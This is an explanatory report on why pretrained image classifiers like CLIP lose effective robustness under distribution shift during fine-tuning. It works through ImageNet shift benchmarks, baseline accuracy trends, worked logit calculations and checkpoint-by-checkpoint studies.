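# How the effective robustness of pretrained image models erodes during fine-tuning

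## Pretrained image models, distribution shift and effective robustness

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and researchers usually judge it by its accuracy on test pictures from the same source as its training pictures. Accuracy nearly always falls when the test pictures come from a different source, even if the classes stay the same, but some models lose much less than others. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web and released in 2021, is far more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than other classifiers with the same accuracy on the usual test pictures. Researchers call this extra accuracy effective robustness.

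To get the best results on a particular task, people usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they train it further on labelled examples of that task. Its accuracy on the task rises, but its effective robustness on other kinds of images tends to shrink toward zero. Researchers have been looking for ways to prevent this since 2021. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, proposes a method for fine-tuning CLIP that is meant to preserve its accuracy on other image styles, such as sketches.

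In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on a test set drawn from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set with the same labels but images collected differently. The terms fit awkwardly before a model has been fine-tuned. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) avoid them in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* because there is no particular reason to call ImageNet in-distribution for a model that has never trained on it. Most of the field uses the terms anyway, and such a model's ID accuracy is its accuracy on the same test set used to measure ID accuracy after fine-tuning.

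### Pretraining and zero-shot classification

Models are usually fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs labeled by crowd workers. Pretraining uses larger datasets. ImageNet-21k, the full database behind the 1,000-class version, has 21,841 classes. Google's internal JFT-300M dataset has 300 million images with noisy labels from 18,291 classes. On both, a network learns by predicting a label from a fixed list. The Big Transfer (BiT) models have versions pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and JFT, which makes them convenient for comparing the datasets. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) used them for most of their experiments in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*.

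CLIP has no fixed list of labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query, so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset. They then trained an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, together with a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length.

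The training is contrastive. Each step takes a batch of N image-text pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and computes the cosine similarity between every image vector and every text vector, N × N values in all. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues had first trained the network to predict captions word by word, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes much more slowly that way. They found that it could learn from the easier task of matching whole captions to images.

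A model that has learned to match pictures with text can classify pictures without seeing a single labelled example from the target dataset. The procedure goes like this:

1. Put each class name into a short sentence, such as "A photo of a lemon."
2. Run the sentences through the text encoder, and place the resulting vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W.
3. Run the new picture x through the image encoder to get its vector g(x).
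4. Multiply the two, g(x)ᵀW, which gives one score per class, and choose the class with the highest score.

This is a zero-shot classifier. It is an ordinary linear classifier on the image features, except that its weights come from the class names, so the wording affects its accuracy. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, for example, and the word "crane" alone cannot distinguish them. Using the sentence instead of the bare name raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 different sentences added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs.

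Zero-shot classification does not strictly require text. Andreassen and colleagues turned a BiT model into a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by matching its JFT classes to ImageNet classes.

Radford and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect zero-shot models to be robust. Unlike a classifier trained on ImageNet, a zero-shot model cannot pick up regularities that hold only in that dataset. They caution that it can still rely on misleading regularities that its pretraining data shares with the test set.

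### Linear probing and end-to-end fine-tuning

A classifier consists of an encoder, which turns an image x into features, and a head, the last layer, which turns the features into class scores. Wortsman and colleagues write the model as f(x, θ) = g(x, V)ᵀW, where V is the encoder's weights, W is the head's, and θ is both together. Fine-tuning adjusts weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which penalises giving the correct class a low probability, over the labelled examples.

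Linear probing adjusts only W and leaves V as pretraining left it, so it can change how much each feature counts toward each class but not the features themselves. End-to-end fine-tuning adjusts both V and W. For CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues start end-to-end fine-tuning from the zero-shot head. The text encoder supplies that head and is not used afterward. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* points out that ordinary fine-tuning updates only the image encoder, whereas newer methods keep the text side in the training.

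End-to-end fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on the target dataset, but Radford and colleagues judged CLIP mainly by linear probing. They argued that fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and so can hide weaknesses left by pretraining, while a linear probe exposes them. A linear classifier also has far fewer settings to tune, which mattered because comparing 66 models on 27 datasets already meant tuning 1,782 separate evaluations.

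### The test sets

A distribution shift is any systematic difference between training and test images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified pictures from a different source, from synthetic shifts, where existing images are altered with noise, blur, simulated fog or deliberately misleading perturbations. The distinction matters in practice because, across the paper's 204 ImageNet models, robustness to synthetic shifts gave little or no robustness to natural ones. Research on the robustness of fine-tuned CLIP models relies mainly on five natural shifts from ImageNet and one from the smaller dataset CIFAR-10.

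**ImageNetV2** is the mildest of these shifts. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the procedure behind the original test set as closely as possible. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk were shown grids of 48 Flickr photographs, with upload dates in a similar period to the originals, and selected the ones that belonged to a given class. The new test set has 10,000 images, ten per class. Models' accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

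It is not obvious why the new images are harder. In the standard version of ImageNetV2, workers selected the average image 73% of the time, close to the 71% for the original test images. Recht and colleagues also built a version from the ten images per class that workers selected most often, and models scored about 2 points higher on it than on ImageNet. Both versions come from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, yet a small change in the selection rule moved accuracy by 14 points.

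**ImageNet-R** ("renditions") is a larger distribution shift. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced it as a set of 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery and sketches (*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). The 200 classes are ones for which renditions are easy to find (strawberries more than radiators) and mistakes are serious, unlike confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier, which few people could tell apart in a drawing. ImageNet itself has few such images because its annotators were told to accept only photographs (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021).

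**ImageNet-Sketch** has 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) built the dataset by searching for 100 images per class, removing the irrelevant ones by hand, and adding flipped or rotated copies where fewer than 50 remained. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two datasets are not fully independent evidence.

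**ObjectNet** consists of photographs that crowd workers took for the dataset with a mobile app, varying the objects' backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, gives its size as 50,000 images in 313 categories, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers can be tested only on the overlapping categories, which contain 18,574 images according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). The licence forbids training on the dataset. The first evaluations reported drops of 40 to 45 points. Some of the labels were later questioned, though Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains after correcting for this.

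**ImageNet-A** differs from the other test sets because its photographs were selected for one network's errors. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) collected photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, then removed every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, leaving 7,500 unmodified photographs. This selection affects how other models score. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A and that scores rise steeply above that point, so they had to fit the trend in two pieces.

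**CIFAR-10** is a much smaller benchmark, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its images come from Tiny Images, a larger collection sorted by some 75,000 keywords. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built **CIFAR-10.1** for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by choosing about 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10. The mix matters because the keywords behind a class can be unexpectedly specific; the most common one for airplane, for example, is "stealth_bomber". The accuracy of widely used networks fell from 93% on the old test images to about 85% on the new ones.

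When a test set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, ID accuracy must be measured on those same classes. For ObjectNet, ID accuracy is accuracy on the ImageNet test images from the 113 shared classes. For ImageNet-R, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also limits the model's answers to the 200 classes in the test set. A model's accuracy on ImageNet-R can exceed its accuracy on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes because choosing among 200 well-separated options is easier.

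### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues argue that OOD accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness because it also depends on how accurate the model is without the shift. In their hypothetical example, one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model has higher OOD accuracy but loses 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

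The drop in accuracy under distribution shift is also an inadequate measure of robustness, because it varies with ID accuracy. In the results of Recht and colleagues, AlexNet, from 2012, loses 12.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a much stronger network from 2018 loses 10.7, though nobody had specifically tried to make it robust. A fair comparison is therefore with other models that have the same ID accuracy.

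That is what effective robustness measures:

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

Here acc_in(f) and acc_out(f) are the ID and OOD accuracies of a model f, and β is the baseline trend, a curve that gives the expected OOD accuracy at each ID accuracy. Researchers fit β to many models trained only on the reference dataset, separately for each shifted test set. A model on the curve has ρ = 0, and a model with ρ = 5 has an OOD accuracy five percentage points above it. Andreassen and colleagues describe values above 1 point as exceedingly rare.

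Fitting β requires a choice of scale. Recht and colleagues drew a straight line through the raw percentages and got, for ImageNetV2, an expected accuracy of 1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. The line serves well in the range where their models lie, but it cannot be right everywhere: it predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%, and only 90.8% for a perfect one. The usual remedy is to stretch the scale near its ends with the logit function,

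logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)),

the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% has logit 0, 90% has logit 2.2, and 99% has logit 4.6, so on this scale the step from 90% to 99% is slightly longer than the step from 50% to 90%. This makes sense if one counts errors, which fall tenfold between 90% and 99%. A straight line in logits, turned back into percentages, becomes a gentle curve that never leaves the range from 0 to 100%. Andreassen and colleagues compared the fits for ImageNet and ImageNetV2: the line accounts for 98.4% of the variance with raw accuracies and 99.6% with logits. The probit, a similar transform based on the normal distribution, does almost as well.

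Taori and colleagues define a second quantity, because a high ρ can be worthless. Relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc_out(f′) − acc_out(f),

the plain change in OOD accuracy when some intervention turns model f into model f′. Their own results show why it is needed. Networks that had trained on deliberately perturbed images averaged an effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames. For the ResNet-50 versions, relative robustness on the same test averaged −8.5 points. These models stood well above the trend for their accuracy and were still worse, on the shifted images themselves, than the networks they were supposed to improve. A useful intervention needs both numbers to be positive.

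### A worked example: CLIP on ImageNetV2

Fine-tuning can raise OOD accuracy while lowering effective robustness. The surpluses below are calculated from the results of two papers. The baseline is the logit fit from Andreassen and colleagues, and the accuracies are those that Wortsman and colleagues measured for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, the best-performing of the original CLIP models.

The fit for ImageNetV2 has slope 0.9225 and intercept −0.4896:

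β(x) = logit⁻¹(0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896)

Zero-shot CLIP scores 76.6% on ImageNet. The logit of 0.766 is 1.186, and multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.604, which is the logit of 0.647. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy should therefore score about 64.7% on ImageNetV2. Zero-shot CLIP scores 70.5%, which is 5.8 points higher.

After end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet, the model scores 86.2% there, which is a logit of 1.832. The line maps this to a logit of 1.200, or an expected ImageNetV2 accuracy of 76.9%. The model scores 76.8%, so its effective robustness is −0.1 percentage points. Linear probing gives a similar result, with 85.2% on ImageNet, 75.8% on ImageNetV2 and an effective robustness of 0.3 points.

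The fine-tuned model scores 6.3 points higher on ImageNetV2 than the zero-shot model, but its effective robustness is gone. An ordinary model whose ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2% would have gained about 12.2 points on ImageNetV2. CLIP gained about half of that, which erased the advantage its zero-shot version had over ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

With 10,000 test images, sampling error can move a measured accuracy by up to about 1 point either way, so surpluses of −0.1 and 0.3 points are indistinguishable from zero, but 5.8 is not. The baseline at 86.2% ImageNet accuracy is an extrapolation, because the models that Recht and colleagues tested reached at most 83%. Their straight-line fit to raw percentages would give almost the same surplus for the zero-shot model, 5.7 points, but 1.3 points for the fine-tuned one. The logit fit is better, but most of the surplus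 disappears under either fit.

ImageNetV2 is also the kindest of the five test sets. These are the accuracies that Wortsman and colleagues report for the same model, in percent:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | End-to-end fine-tuning | Change, zero-shot to end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
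| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

For the shifted sets, the last column gives the relative robustness of end-to-end fine-tuning, which is positive only for ImageNetV2. Accuracy falls on the other four, so the loss of robustness is clear without a baseline, and on each of them it falls more with end-to-end fine-tuning than with linear probing. Radford and colleagues had found the same split between test sets when they fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features. They suggested that ImageNetV2 shares in gains otherwise specific to ImageNet because it copies the way ImageNet was made. They did not know whether end-to-end fine-tuning would produce the same split, but for this model it does.

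## The accuracy trend across many models and how it affects the measured loss

Effective robustness is the gap between a model's measured accuracy and its expected accuracy, so a measured loss is reliable only if the expected accuracy is. The expected accuracy comes from the baseline trend, which is an empirical regularity that does not exist for some pairs of test sets. If researchers fit the trend to the wrong models or read it on the wrong scale, a pretrained model could appear to lose robustness during fine-tuning when its robustness has changed little.

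### The models behind the baseline

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The collection includes 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet without a focus on robustness, 86 models that use a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 models trained on much more data. Only the standard models determine the baseline trend.

On ImageNetV2 the trend fits the standard models almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 (r² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for). Among models with more than 76% accuracy on ImageNet, those above the line were mainly ones trained on more data, and they were only slightly above it. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. One network trained on Google's JFT-300M had 1.1, and another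 had −0.23. More diverse training data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. Zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 5.8 points, nearly three times that of the network trained on 11,000 classes.

The amount of training data alone does not seem to change effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from 1/2 to 1/32, and on subsets with 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed, but the models stayed on the ImageNetV2 trend.

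*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for such trends more widely, in over 3,000 models that ranged from modern networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests. On the probit scale, the fits had an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years than the training images. The old methods fell on the same lines as the modern networks. The logit fit from Andreassen and colleagues that the worked example used is equally close for ImageNet, and their CIFAR-10 fit has an R² of 0.998.

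Camelyon17 is the best-known exception. It contains patches of lymph-node tissue examined for the spread of breast cancer, and the task is to tell whether a patch contains a tumour when its slide comes from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Effective robustness has no useful meaning on a dataset like this because there is no expected OOD accuracy to subtract.

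Exceptions to the trend are common outside the standard benchmarks. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) plotted fine-tuned networks on 172 pairs of datasets and found four kinds of result: a clear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, a vertical line (similar ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy), a horizontal line (no model does well OOD), and a shapeless cloud. Researchers therefore have to check that a trend exists before measuring effective robustness on a new task.

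### Why there might be a line at all

Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model that produces a linear accuracy trend. Each input x is a point in d dimensions with a label y of 1 or −1, and the inputs in each class are normally distributed around the mean μy with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θᵀx, where θ is a vector of length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

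Now suppose that the distribution shifts. The mean μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy and applying the probit, Φ⁻¹, gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_out) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_in) + (β/γσ) · θᵀΔ.

The first term is a straight line that is the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the overlap between the classifier's direction θ and the shift direction Δ. When a classifier is trained only on ID data, θ is independent of Δ, and independent directions in a space of high dimension d are nearly perpendicular. Their overlap is of order 1/√d, so all such classifiers lie close to the line.

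Pretraining data that contains information about Δ can make the overlap positive, which puts the model above the line. Miller and colleagues do not analyse fine-tuning in this setting, but the formula implies that fine-tuning would remove this extra accuracy if it turned θ away from Δ. The two-Gaussian model is best taken as an illustration, because photographs do not follow such a simple distribution.

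The theory makes one testable prediction, that the linear trend should hold if noise added to the images has the same covariance as the images themselves. On the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.93 with noise of this kind and 0.44 with noise equally strong in every direction.

### The ceiling objection

In the formula above, a given overlap with Δ adds a constant on the probit scale, not a constant number of percentage points. That constant adds fewer points at high accuracy, where fewer errors remain, so a surplus measured in points could shrink during fine-tuning just because the model became more accurate.

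As a check, the table gives the worked example in logits. It shows the effective robustness of CLIP ViT-L/14@336px on ImageNetV2, calculated from the same accuracies and baseline as before.

| Model | Expected logit | Measured logit | Surplus in logits | Surplus in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.604 | 0.871 | +0.27 | +5.8 |
| Linear probing | 1.125 | 1.142 | +0.02 | +0.3 |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | 1.200 | 1.197 | 0.00 | −0.1 |

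The surplus disappears on this scale too. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about ±0.05 logits, so of the three values, only +0.27 is clearly different from zero.

The ceiling explains about 1.4 of the 5.9 points lost. If the fine-tuned model had kept its advantage of 0.27 logits, it would have scored about 81.3% on ImageNetV2, 4.4 points above the trend. The remaining 4.5 points of the loss need a different explanation.

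The fine-tuned model also had room to do better on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues point out that people are about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so an ideal classifier would have no gap between them. The trend predicts a gap of 11.9 points for a model with zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, and CLIP's actual gap is about half that. At the fine-tuned model's accuracy, the predicted gap is 9.3 points, and the model's actual gap is no smaller. On the other four test sets in the worked example, fine-tuning lowered accuracy, which a ceiling on accuracy cannot cause.

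### A baseline that covers the pretraining data

A more serious objection is that the baseline comes from standard ImageNet models, which trained on images just like those in the ImageNet test set, whereas zero-shot CLIP did not. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy may therefore understate its general ability, in which case the trend would predict too low an accuracy for it on every other test set.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images. Each group appeared robust when the ID test set came from the other group's training data. When Shi and colleagues plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, most of the YFCC trend lay above the ImageNet trend. They then made a second ID test set from held-out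 YFCC images, labelled automatically by matching captions to class names. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on that set, the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

Miller and colleagues had seen something similar with CIFAR-10. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet networks that classified its images zero-shot, without training on them. The ImageNet networks followed a trend closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a remake of its test set. Fitting the ID dataset therefore causes some of the usual drop in accuracy on the remake, but not all of it, because the ImageNet networks were also less accurate on the remake.

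Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies at once:

β(x, y) = logit⁻¹(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here x is accuracy on ImageNet, y is accuracy on the test set made from the web data, and the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from a regression. On the logit scale, the equation describes a plane instead of a line. One plane was fitted to 103 models trained on ImageNet, YFCC or mixtures of the two, and another to 107 models with YFCC replaced by LAION-15M, a different set of captioned web images.

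The CLIP models' average surplus over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet fell from 6.0 points to zero for the LAION models and from 2.6 to 0.8 for the YFCC models. Part of this drop results from the fitting method, because models used to fit a plane cannot all lie far above it.

Shi and colleagues downloaded OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, which are a better test because they were left out of the fit. Their surplus fell from 4.7 points to 0.4 on ImageNetV2, from 6.9 to −1.4 on ObjectNet, and from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 to 7.5, so some of the surplus remained. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers once the comparison controls for accuracy on both kinds of data.

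This matters for fine-tuning, because a model cannot lose a surplus that it never had. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their CLIP models on ImageNet. These are the mean surpluses over the four test sets, in percentage points:

| Pretraining data | Model | One ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Zero-shot | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| YFCC | Fine-tuned end-to-end | −0.99 | −0.25 |
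| LAION | Zero-shot | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| LAION | Fine-tuned end-to-end | −1.29 | 2.01 |

Effective robustness computed from one ID test set is lower for fine-tuned models than for zero-shot models, whether they were pretrained on YFCC or LAION. When it is computed from two ID test sets, it is about 1 point lower after fine-tuning for YFCC models and higher for LAION models. The comparison is rough because the zero-shot and fine-tuned rows may not cover the same models, and because the LAION average of 2.01 combines +7.5 on ImageNet-Sketch with −2.3 on ObjectNet. Still, it gives no sign of a general loss beyond what the two ID accuracies predict.

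OpenAI's CLIP became less accurate on sketches and renditions after fine-tuning, regardless of the baseline. The two-test-set baseline changes the explanation for this fall in OOD accuracy. It suggests that fine-tuning trades some accuracy on web images for accuracy on ImageNet, and that OOD accuracy follows from the two together. Zero-shot CLIP's surplus OOD accuracy would then reflect the variety of its training images more than any special ability to generalise.

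*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this view. When CLIP models were trained on subsets of LAION that contained only natural images or only renditions, their ability to generalise from one domain to the other dropped to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. ImageNet-R may hardly count as out-of-distribution for a CLIP model trained on the open web, a problem that Shi and colleagues also acknowledge.

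The new baseline requires knowing what every model trained on, so it cannot be used for models with private training data, such as the CLIP model in the worked example. The training distribution is also unclear for a model made by averaging weights. One such method, WiSE-FT, interpolates between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. It kept a mean surplus of 4.7 points on LAION under the two-test-set baseline, but Shi and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion from this result.

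### Different trends for different test sets

How well a trend fits depends on the test set and the models included. The table lists the published R² values for four of the five ImageNet shifts. Where a cell has two values, the first is from a fit using one ID test set and the second is from a fit using two.

| Test set | Standard ImageNet models (Taori and colleagues) | ImageNet and YFCC models (Shi and colleagues) | ImageNet and LAION models (Shi and colleagues) |
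|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.990 / 0.999 | 0.992 / 0.999 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 | 0.903 / 0.936 | 0.849 / 0.906 |
| ImageNet-R | – | 0.879 / 0.965 | 0.216 / 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | – | 0.928 / 0.945 | 0.281 / 0.937 |

The values of 0.216 and 0.281 come from a gap between two groups of models, not from wide scatter among ImageNet models. LAION models are far more accurate on renditions and sketches than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so one line cannot describe both groups.

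Ordinary models scatter more widely around the trend on ObjectNet. In the comparison with YFCC, the effective robustness of the ImageNet models had a standard deviation of 4.2 points on ObjectNet, compared with 0.5 on ImageNetV2. An effective robustness of 2 points, which would stand out on ImageNetV2, is therefore within the normal spread on ObjectNet.

Taori and colleagues found that on the steep upper part of the ImageNet-A trend, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. An error of half a point in a model's ImageNet accuracy would therefore change its measured effective robustness by at least 4 points. Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out, and the plain change in ImageNet-A accuracy is a safer measure of the effect of fine-tuning.

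Because the trends differ, one model can be on the line for one test set and above it for another, so it makes little sense to say that a model has lost its effective robustness without naming the test set. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a large BiT model pretrained on JFT. By the end of fine-tuning, the model was no longer above the line on ImageNetV2, but it still was on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues had found that models with extra training data were up to 29.1 points above the line on ImageNet-R, but only up to about 2 points above it on ImageNetV2.

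Two papers from 2025 question whether a good fit to the trend is desirable. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) study spurious correlations, which are cues that go with a class in the training data but mislead elsewhere. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such cues, and show that the usual trend disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still had the trend, so they consider these datasets unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness. By that reasoning, the near-perfect line for ImageNetV2 suggests that it is a poor test of whether fine-tuning has taught a model misleading cues.

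In the other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD images each one classified correctly. They then searched for subsets of images on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse, and tested those subsets on models not used in the search. On chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on a subset containing about three quarters of the images. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficult or mislabelled images alone don't explain the reversal.

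A fine-tuned model could likewise fall exactly on the trend while doing badly on some recognisable group of images. The paper did not examine any of the ImageNet test sets, so it is uncertain how much this matters for CLIP. The closest dataset it did examine is PACS, a small dataset where the OOD images are sketches. The largest clearly reversed subset there had only 250 images, or 6% of the total.

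### From many models to the training of one

The baseline trend describes differences between models. Fine-tuning changes a single model over time, and the two need not look alike.

Networks trained from scratch move up the common trend line as they learn. Miller and colleagues tested such networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and they stayed on the line throughout, with an R² of 0.99. Partial training alone therefore doesn't explain why a model has accuracy above the trend partway through fine-tuning.

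Pretrained networks are less predictable. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned followed the same trend as networks trained from scratch. They followed a different trend on iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in pictures from unfamiliar camera traps. The strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also seemed to affect the iWildCam trend.

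Comparing only finished models can hide how ID and OOD accuracy change during training. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze the features, and retrained the last layer of each for between 1 and 10 epochs. Within nearly every network, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of epochs changed. This pattern was not visible when they plotted only the 10-epoch versions of all ten networks. Those points formed a vertical line because the networks had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

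The length of training can even change the sign of the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the correlation became negative when the training labels were noisy and the models fitted them completely, but stayed positive with early stopping.

A trend across models can therefore show that zero-shot CLIP has unusually high OOD accuracy for its ImageNet accuracy and that fine-tuned CLIP does not, but not when the surplus disappeared or whether OOD accuracy rose before it fell. Teney and colleagues recommend analysing each model's epochs separately, which means saving the model repeatedly during fine-tuning and testing every copy.

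## Robustness measured checkpoint by checkpoint during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues tracked effective robustness by testing each model after every epoch of fine-tuning. They found that pretrained models gain effective robustness early on and lose it as they approach their final accuracy, while networks trained from scratch never have any. The pretrained models' OOD accuracy kept rising even as their effective robustness fell. On some test sets, however, fine-tuning can leave CLIP less accurate than it was before.

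### The models and the training runs

In one set of experiments, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned six networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the much larger Wide-ResNet-50-2. They replaced each network's 1,000-class head with a randomly initialized ten-class head, trained all the weights on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and tested every copy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. The six networks are not a random sample, because the researchers first tried about twenty others and kept the six that showed the widest range of effective robustness, as they explain in the 2022 journal version.

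The other set used BiT models in three sizes, called R50x1, R101x3 and R152x4 after their depth and width. The models were pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. All three sizes were tested on the remakes, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, and one large model pretrained on JFT was also tested on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

For the pretrained BiT models, Andreassen and colleagues trained only a new head on frozen features. They call this fine-tuning too, but in this report it is linear probing. Because the features were frozen, changed features cannot explain any robustness these models lost.

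The control runs trained every layer of the same architectures from random weights. Most curves are averages over five runs, but the randomly initialised BiT networks had only one run each because they took so much compute to train. The journal version counts a surplus as significant only if it exceeds the 95% confidence intervals of the ordinary models that define the trend.

### How the surplus rises and falls

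A model with a new random head starts near chance on both test sets, with an effective robustness near zero. Early in fine-tuning, its OOD accuracy rises faster than the trend predicts. Later, it rises more slowly than the trend predicts, so effective robustness shrinks.

By the end of fine-tuning, the models were on or near the trend on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, though the largest JFT model still had an effective robustness of about 1 point on ImageNetV2. That model also kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but less than at its peak. Its accuracy on both levelled off at around 60%, and Andreassen and colleagues do not know why these two test sets differ from ImageNetV2.

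The randomly initialised networks had no significant surplus at any point. Miller and colleagues likewise found that networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 stay on the trend throughout training.

The curve had much the same shape with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, and with a squared-error loss in place of cross-entropy. Andreassen and colleagues also trained each of the six smaller networks both end-to-end and with frozen features. The two versions had about the same effective robustness, though the frozen ones ended with lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

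Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaks is not a practical way to preserve it, because the peak comes too early, while accuracy is still low. In a ranking of models by ImageNet accuracy, the largest JFT model was just below AlexNet at its peak and near the top once fully trained.

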